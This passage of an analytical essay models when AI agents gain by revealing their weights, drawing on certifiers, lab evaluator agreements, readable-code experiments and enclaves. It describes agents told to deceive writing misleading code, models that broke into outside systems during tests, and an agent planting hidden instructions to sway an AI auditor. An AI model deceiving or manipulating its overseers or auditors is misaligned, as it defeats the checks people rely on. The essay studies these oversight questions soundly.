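A counterparty that asks for an agent's weights may be unable to read them, and may not even want to verify the agent's intentions. Suppose 20% of counterparties can read intentions from weights, 25% can find weaknesses, and the two skills are independent. Then 40% have at least one of the skills. If only those counterparties ask for the weights, and all of them do, half of those asking can find weaknesses but can't read intentions.

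Governments' requests for source code have raised the same suspicion. Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017) reports that Russian authorities asked Western companies to show them the code of firewalls, antivirus programs and other security products before approving their sale. The authorities said they were checking that foreign spies had not hidden ways into the software. Current and former American officials suspected that the reviewers were looking for vulnerabilities, but none could name a hack that a review had made possible.

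The requests fit both explanations, because a government would ask for the same code whether it wanted to protect its own networks or attack other people's. They were also becoming more common. One Russian agency reviewed 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, and carried out 28 reviews in the three years before the Reuters article.

A company that refused to submit its code for review could wait indefinitely for permission to sell in Russia, a market expected to be worth $18.4 billion that year. This resembles the model in which counterparties treat silence as the worst sign, because a company had to submit its code whatever the reviewers hoped to learn from it. IBM, SAP and others complied, while Symantec decided the risk to its products was too great and gave up most of its Russian business. Several companies allowed reviews only in secure rooms where nobody could copy the code.

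A review may also harm someone other than the sender. According to Fortune (2017), Hewlett Packard Enterprise let a testing company acting on behalf of a Russian defense agency review the code of ArcSight, a security program that the Pentagon uses. A weakness found there could have harmed the Pentagon more than the company. An AI developer that licenses the same weights to hundreds of businesses would be in a similar position. If it considers only its own losses, its c is too low and it publishes too readily.

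### Repeated dealings

An agent that deals with the same counterparties many times can earn trust through its record, which reduces what it gains by publishing. Its exposure also lasts for as long as attackers can use the file. Let the gain in trust last for G deals, until the agent's record tells readers as much as the weights would, and let the exposure last for E deals, until the owner repairs the weaknesses. With c as the loss per deal, the cutoff becomes

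t = (2c/r) × (E/G)

When c is 0.05 and r is 0.2, the bottom half of agents stay silent if E and G are equal. Only the bottom quarter stay silent if the owner repairs weaknesses within two deals but the record takes four deals to become convincing. If the record takes two deals and the repairs take four, no agents publish.

A badly disposed agent can behave well until a large enough prize appears, so G may be large, which favors publishing. But a repair also makes the published file outdated, so it may end both the exposure and the gain in trust, which brings E/G back toward 1.

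Counterparties' ability to analyze weights also changes over time. Daley warns that a country that hands over data must consider what an adversary could infer from it with future systems. The same applies to published weights, which the owner can't withdraw. Better tools may eventually let many more counterparties read the agent's intentions too, but that helps the owner only if it still uses the agent or if people expect its newer agents to be similar. An attacker can benefit from old weights whenever a weakness in them remains in the current version.

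### A single large reader

When an agent faces only one counterparty, r is the probability that the counterparty is a reader. If the agent knows the counterparty is a reader, r is 1 and the cutoff falls to 2c. But a government or a very large firm that can afford to analyze weights can often dictate terms too. Country 1 dictated terms in the weak-point example, where country 2 would have gained nothing from proof of strength.

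Suppose the agent in the model keeps only a fraction s of any increase in the reader's estimate. The cutoff is then 2c/(r·s). If the counterparty is certain to be able to read the weights and s is 0.2, half of agents stay silent, the same share as when one counterparty in five can read them and the agent keeps the full benefit. Ali and colleagues find that when a receiver can use what it learns against the sender, some equilibria leave the sender worse off than if it had no evidence to disclose. An agent may therefore be worse off merely because everybody knows it could publish its weights.

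Britain's examination of Huawei's telecommunications equipment shows what an expert reader can learn. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* explains that Huawei funded an evaluation center staffed by independent experts, with an oversight board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The center had trouble confirming that the source code it examined was the code in the products on sale. It studied four products in depth and had reliably rebuilt the distributed version of only one from source.

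The experts found serious weaknesses. The board attributed them to poor engineering and said a range of attackers could exploit them, according to the South China Morning Post. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's summary, adds that the board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The board still offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. In Skadden's view, the findings also strengthened American officials' existing security concerns.

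Huawei's case is an imperfect test of the model, because the center's job was to assess security rather than the company's intentions, and good engineering would have produced a more flattering report. But Huawei had given an expert reader access for years, and the best-documented result was a list of weaknesses. The same could happen to an agent that shows its weights to one powerful counterparty, since a reader who can analyze the weights won't necessarily learn more about the agent's intentions than about its flaws.

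### Correlated skills

The cutoff t = 2k × (a/r) depends on how many counterparties can read the weights and how many can find weaknesses in them, but not on whether the same counterparties can do both. This is reasonable if a reader's trust is worth as much to the agent when that reader also finds a weakness. But if the reader exploits the weakness instead of dealing fairly, its trust is worth nothing to the agent, and only readers who can't find weaknesses add to the agent's gain.

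Suppose 20% of counterparties can read the weights, 25% can find weaknesses, and c is 0.05. If no counterparty has both skills, the bottom half of agents stay silent, as before. If the skills are independent, 5% of counterparties have both, which leaves 15% whose trust is worth having, and the share of agents that stay silent rises to two-thirds. If every reader can also find weaknesses, no agent publishes.

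The overlap may be large, since the big laboratories have the staff and computers for both tasks. Governments have also used arms inspections for both purposes. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both sides quietly accepted.

But skilled counterparties may have more to lose by exploiting an agent. Suppose every reader can also find weaknesses, but readers are established firms that would never exploit an agent because they want to keep dealing with many of them. Then only the 5% of counterparties who can find weaknesses but not read intentions are dangerous. The exposure loss falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and only the bottom tenth of agents stay silent. So the same overlap in skills can leave anywhere from a tenth of agents to all of them silent, depending on how readers use the weaknesses they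 find.

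## Ways to inform a counterparty that cannot read weights

If a counterparty can't read an agent's weights, the agent can show them to an expert, write out its policy in readable code, or let software examine the weights in an environment that leaks nothing. The counterparty can also hire a stronger AI system to read them. A good remedy lets more counterparties learn what the agent is disposed to do without helping them find its weaknesses, so it lowers the ratio a/r. Every remedy requires the counterparty to trust something new, such as an evaluator, a chip or another AI system, and that trust may be misplaced.

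### How much a certifier reveals

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that learns a seller's quality and chooses what to tell buyers. In the markets Lizzeri considered, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and can still collect a large share of the gains from trade.

The five-type example shows why. Suppose the certifier gives a certificate to any seller who pays, and buyers assume that a seller without one is a 1. If every seller pays, buyers value a certified seller at the average, 3, so each seller will pay up to 2 for a certificate. The certifier earns 2 per seller and buyers learn nothing. If the certificate instead stated the seller's exact type, the certifier's best single fee would be 1.5. Only the 3s, 4s and 5s would pay it, and revenue would fall to 0.9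 per seller.

Every developer might pay for an "audited" badge for its AI agent because an agent without one looks bad. To judge how informative the badge is, a counterparty could ask how many applicants fail, though a low failure rate might also mean that developers of badly disposed agents don't apply. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

A vague certificate can inform buyers better than a precise one. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) considers sellers who do not know their own quality until a certifier tells them, much as a developer may not know what its agent's weights dispose it to do. A certifier that maximizes profit sells a precise certificate at a price that only some sellers pay. Buyers then can't tell whether a seller without a certificate got a bad result or never applied. A less precise certificate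 can be cheaper, so more sellers get one and disclose the result. Asseyer and Weksler report that about half of American municipal bonds have a credit rating, a fine-grained certificate, while the much coarser Energy Star label covers 96% of the American dishwasher market. The two markets differ in many other ways, so this is only an illustration.

A vague certificate, such as a bare "pass," also gives attackers almost nothing to use, while still informing a counterparty that cannot read the weights. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note in *Coarse Grades* that certifiers with pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. An AI agent's exact results would include the inputs that made it misbehave, which an attacker could reuse.

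The counterparty must trust the certifier's honesty, and this matters more when the certificate is informative. According to *Opacity and honest certification* (2013), producers have a reason to bribe a certifier whose verdict buyers take seriously, but not one that reveals nothing.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2025, outside testing of AI models was mostly optional and limited. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced that developers could have the company test their models and then choose whether to share the results with government safety institutes. A counterparty that saw no result therefore again had to interpret its absence. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that both relaxed some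 external safeguards for the tests, and that Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in two OpenAI models. A rival developer has the expertise to evaluate a model, but it is also well placed to exploit any weakness it finds.

Evaluators gained much deeper access in the autumn of 2026, after models from both companies broke into outside organizations' systems during tests. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes how six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

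Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. The third tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. Anthropic can require redactions in the second and third tiers, but evaluators may challenge them publicly.

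OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. Another evaluator, Goodfire, will analyze the models' internals. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

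These evaluators can examine training data and earlier versions of a model, and ask the engineers why they made a change. No counterparty could learn these things from a weight file. The evaluators should therefore judge intentions better than an outsider with only the weights, although none of the agreements guarantees that they will find a hidden aim.

### When evaluators' findings don't reach counterparties

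In the earlier market example, readers protected non-readers only if at least 60% of customers were readers, because each reader could only refuse to buy. A reader that publishes its findings can protect others even if it is the only reader.

Suppose an agent shows its weights only to an evaluator that judges its trustworthiness perfectly. A counterparty that hears and believes the finding learns as much as one that can read the weights, so r becomes the share of counterparties that hear and believe it. Suppose this share is 30% and the exposure loss c falls from 0.05 to 0.01 because nobody else gets the file. The cutoff 2c/r is then about 0.07, so only the bottom 7% of agents avoid evaluation. If agents instead had to publish their weights and only 5% of counterparties could read them, no agent would publish. But if no more than 2% of counterparties hear and believe the evaluator's finding,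 no agent submits to evaluation either.

Findings may not reach counterparties when the developer controls what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both still seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI says it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. Some of the dispute is hard to avoid, since the same detail can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers can at least take the refusal into account.

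A published finding may also not cover what the counterparty needs to know. The nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report, but a small manufacturer can't learn from that review whether an AI purchasing agent will keep its commitments. The agent may also run on a modified version of the model or follow instructions that the evaluator never saw.

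Even a relevant finding is useful only if counterparties have reason to believe it. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said, in public writing or in interviews for CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who fear dismissal may tell evaluators less.

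### Agents that show readable code

An agent could also let counterparties read a program that makes its decisions. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* explains why one neural network can't simply take another's weights as input. A network big enough to read its partner has more weights, so the partner would have to grow to read it. Reordering a network's hidden units also changes its weight file without changing what the network does, so very different files can produce the same behavior.

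In the paper's experiments, each agent therefore wrote its policy as a program. OpenAI's o4-mini read the partner's program, wrote a response, and improved it using the results of play and automatic error checks. In three simple coordination games, the agents quickly reached the best joint outcome. In a harder game, where two players had to collect food together on a grid, results varied widely and got worse in the later stages. The players wanted the same outcomes in all these games, so neither had a reason to write misleading code.

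*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* measures how well language models can read such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They also tested versions in which random strings replaced every name in the code. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

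| Model | Original code, direct answer | Original code, step-by-step reasoning | Scrambled names, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2 | 79.7 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4 | 75.1 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 81.7 |

The best model, o4-mini, which reasons step by step without a special prompt, scored 87.6% on the original code and 84.2% on code with scrambled names. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

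These scores show that many more counterparties can read code than weights. But the test covered only what a program would do against one very simple opponent, and the best model was still wrong about one program in eight. A counterparty can do better by also running the program against other opponents, which takes almost no computing power.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi-K2 play repeated games by writing programs. Before each round, an agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous round and then write a new one. The researchers told some agents to cooperate without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to maximize their own payoff, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the agents told to deceive often wrote code designed to mislead, but they did not earn much more than their opponents.

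Readable code did not eliminate deception, though. In a simulation where more successful types of agent became more common, a population of deceivers and a population of cooperators were each stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where players collected colored coins, the purely self-interested agents took over.

Code also exposes weaknesses. The deceptive agents also made the most attempts to exploit a flaw in their opponent's earlier program. Since readers use the same skill to find a program's purpose and its flaws, a/r is probably close to 1. That may still be much better than the ratio for weights. In the earlier model with k at 0.2, a ratio of 1 would lead 60% of agents to disclose even if non-readers ignored the act of disclosure.

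### Proving that the code governs the agent

In these experiments, the researchers' software ran the programs that the agents submitted, so there was no doubt that the submitted code determined play. Outside the laboratory, an agent could show its counterparty an honest program and run a different one. DiGiovanni and Clifton identify this as an obstacle to any scheme in which agents share source code. British experts had the same problem with Huawei's products.

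One solution is to give sole control over an action to a program that the counterparty can read. Suppose a bank will release a buyer's deposit only when a program instructs it to, and the program returns the deposit if the goods do not arrive within ten days. The buyer can read the program and trust the bank to run it. She does not need to know what the seller's agent intends to do with the deposit, because the agent cannot withdraw it.

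This protection covers only what the program controls. The agent could still deliver poor goods or pass the buyer's plans to a rival. The program might also use the agent's neural network to decide whether a delivery is "acceptable", and the decision would then depend again on weights the buyer cannot read. A short policy in plain English is easier to read than code but proves less, because no machine enforces it. Like any ordinary promise, its value depends on the law and the agent's reputation.

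### Conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy for the country with a weak point is a device that discloses information only if the other side has committed itself to using it fairly. With the numbers from the earlier example, it could work as follows:

1. Each country submits a device that contains the same plan. Country 2 will reveal its type, and country 1 will leave the weak point alone and offer 0.7 of the territory to a strong opponent or 0.2 to a weak one.
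2. Before disclosing anything, each device checks that the other is identical to it.
3. If the devices match, country 2's device reveals the information and both devices carry out the plan.
4. If they don't match, country 2's device reveals nothing, and country 2 falls back on the response that most discourages cheating.

A strong country 2 now gets 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it could expect from war, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others punished it. These outcomes include every efficient one.

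Requiring identical devices would stop two honest agents from cooperating if their developers had written the same plan differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a program that simulates its counterpart and cooperates if the counterpart would cooperate with it. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, the program has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking, and a shared random signal makes both programs stop at the same point. A cheater can exploit this, but its gain is at most

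u × ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

where u is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, the limit is about 2% of u.

The method reduces exposure but doesn't help a receiver understand what it sees. The programs must also be able to simulate each other, and anyone relying on them must know that the programs control the agents' actions. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no existing AI system had the transparency and ability to commit that this requires, and that nobody yet knew how to build their program with neural networks.

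Another proposal is a secure box in which copies of two agents read each other's full code. The copies report only what the agents have agreed to reveal, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. If neither copy can read intentions from weights, though, the box protects the weights but doesn't make them any easier to understand.

### Enclaves that delete what they were shown

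The closest existing technology to such a box is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read. An enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed proof of which program it is running. *Conditional Recall* reports that this protection slows language models on Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%. But researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring memory timing and by other indirect methods.

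*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using enclaves to sell inventions. An inventor has to describe an invention to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. AI agents for both sides therefore negotiate inside an enclave. If they agree, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything. The agents may make mistakes, so the buyer limits what its agent can spend, and the inventor's agent can reject a low offer.

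To protect valuable secrets, the inventor can split the information among enclaves run by different companies, so that at least k of them would have to collude to steal it. Let p be the chance of detecting each company's breach and C the penalty if the theft comes to light. Collusion does not pay if the secret is worth no more than

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

If p is 20% and C is $1 million, one enclave can protect a secret worth $250,000, and five can protect a secret worth about $10.3 million. An inventor with a more valuable secret can choose to show only part of it. An agent can't easily do this with its weights, because part of a network does not behave like the whole.

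The scheme needs another change to work for weights, because the buyer of an invention needs the invention itself, whereas a counterparty needs only a conclusion about the agent. The enclave should therefore delete the weights even if the deal goes ahead, and release only the result of an audit. The agent's owner also has to check the audit program beforehand, because even a yes-or-no answer can reveal an attack. A dishonest counterparty could use the program to test whether a particular message makes the agent cut its price, and then use that message in the negotiation if it works.

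If the enclave works, it greatly reduces the number of counterparties who can find weaknesses, but it does not make the audit program better at detecting intentions. The enclave could also make a refusal to disclose more informative. *Conditional Recall* points out that the unraveling theory assumes nobody can take back a disclosure. Once an agent can show its weights and have them deleted, it can no longer credibly say that it refuses only because it fears exploitation.

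### Ten models judge whether an enclave is secure

An enclave affects an agent's behavior only if the agent believes the enclave is secure. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested ten language models, each acting as an inventor's agent answering a buyer's questions. Each model was run five times on every combination of ten inventions and four descriptions of the surroundings, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

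| What the inventor's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It was in an enclave, with no proof | 0.445 |
| It was in an enclave, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It was in an enclave, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

Claiming in the prompt that the models were in an enclave was enough to make them reveal more. A passed check added little on average because some models revealed more and others less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640 and GPT-5.2's barely changed, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each revealed about 71% less than without the check. A failed check made all ten models reveal less, by 40% to 99%.

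Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models can recognize danger but can't reliably verify safety. The experiment may be a little unfair to the cautious models, because there was no enclave and the attestation was a word returned by a simulated tool, so a model that ignored it was not wrong. Disclosure is also an indirect measure of what a model believes about its surroundings. But the wide differences between models are a problem for any scheme that depends on agents sharing more when they are safe. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, Bottazzi and Park found that language models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in secure zones.

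The models in this experiment were disclosing information rather than receiving it, but a counterparty that receives an audit result from an enclave has to make a similar judgment. It must decide whether the attestation is genuine, which program it covers and whether the weights inside the enclave belong to the agent it will deal with. If it can't check these things, the enclave is as opaque to it as the weights were, and it may need an engineer or a simple tool from a trusted supplier to check the attestation.

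### Cryptographic proofs about a model

Cryptography could replace some of the trust in hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then provide a zero-knowledge proof that those weights give certain answers to certain questions. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights, and the counterparty can check it with standard software.

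A cryptographic proof could show that an agent passed a test with 1,000 questions, or that the agent now negotiating is the one an evaluator examined in March. The counterparty should choose the questions after the developer has committed to the weights, so that the developer can't train the agent to pass. These proofs take far more computation than running the model, which makes them hard to use for large networks.

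A proof also covers only a precise statement, such as "the agent refused bribes in these 1,000 cases", and not a vague one like "the agent is honest". Cryptography can therefore guarantee that somebody ran a test correctly, but it can't make the test a better measure of intentions. The proof alone also doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the committed weights later. The developer would have to supply a proof with each answer or run the agent in an enclave to guarantee that.

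### AI systems as hired readers

A counterparty with little expertise can also use a stronger AI system to analyze what it receives. This clearly works for source code. A firm whose own software analyzes programs no better than Qwen 2.5 can get better predictions by using o4-mini or a newer model instead. The gain is less certain for weights, because automated auditors missed most of the hidden behaviors in the hardest test cases.

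Whether a hired reader is worth the money depends on the size of the deal. Suppose one agent in ten is badly disposed and would cost the counterparty $5,000, and a reader catches 58% of such agents without accusing honest ones. Its report is then worth $290 on average, or $110 if it catches only 22%. If a report costs $300, a single firm would not buy it in either case, but ten firms dealing with the same agent could share one for $30 each. They would in effect have set up an evaluator that works for the receivers rather than the developer.

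The reader must also be independent of the agent. If both come from the same developer, the reader may share the agent's blind spots, or the developer may have trained it to overlook them. A second reader from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. If each reader misses 42% of badly disposed agents and their errors are independent, both miss about 18%. An agent can also try to influence its reader by including reassuring claims or hidden instructions in its answers. Bottazzi and Park's models revealed more after an unsupported claim about security, so a reader might also trust such claims too readily.

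A hired reader may also find weaknesses in the agent. A counterparty can now ask the same AI system to look for signs of deceit and for messages that make the agent cut its price, even if it could do neither before. If the system is better at finding such messages than at detecting deceit, cheap AI readers will raise a/r. The system's supplier could refuse requests for attacks, but an honest auditor and an attacker may ask very similar questions.

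Receivers find it harder to avoid overconfidence when someone else reads the weights for them. The receivers who trusted their own sums too much could at least tell when the arithmetic felt difficult. A firm that gets a clear report of "no evidence of deceptive intent" has no such warning, and the report may be worded just as confidently whether the weight reader catches 20% of bad agents or 90%.

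The firm can measure the reader's error rate without being able to read weights itself, by giving the reader some models with planted aims and some without and counting the mistakes. But small tests leave a lot of doubt. A reader that finds eight of ten planted aims could have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and that rate applies only to planted aims.
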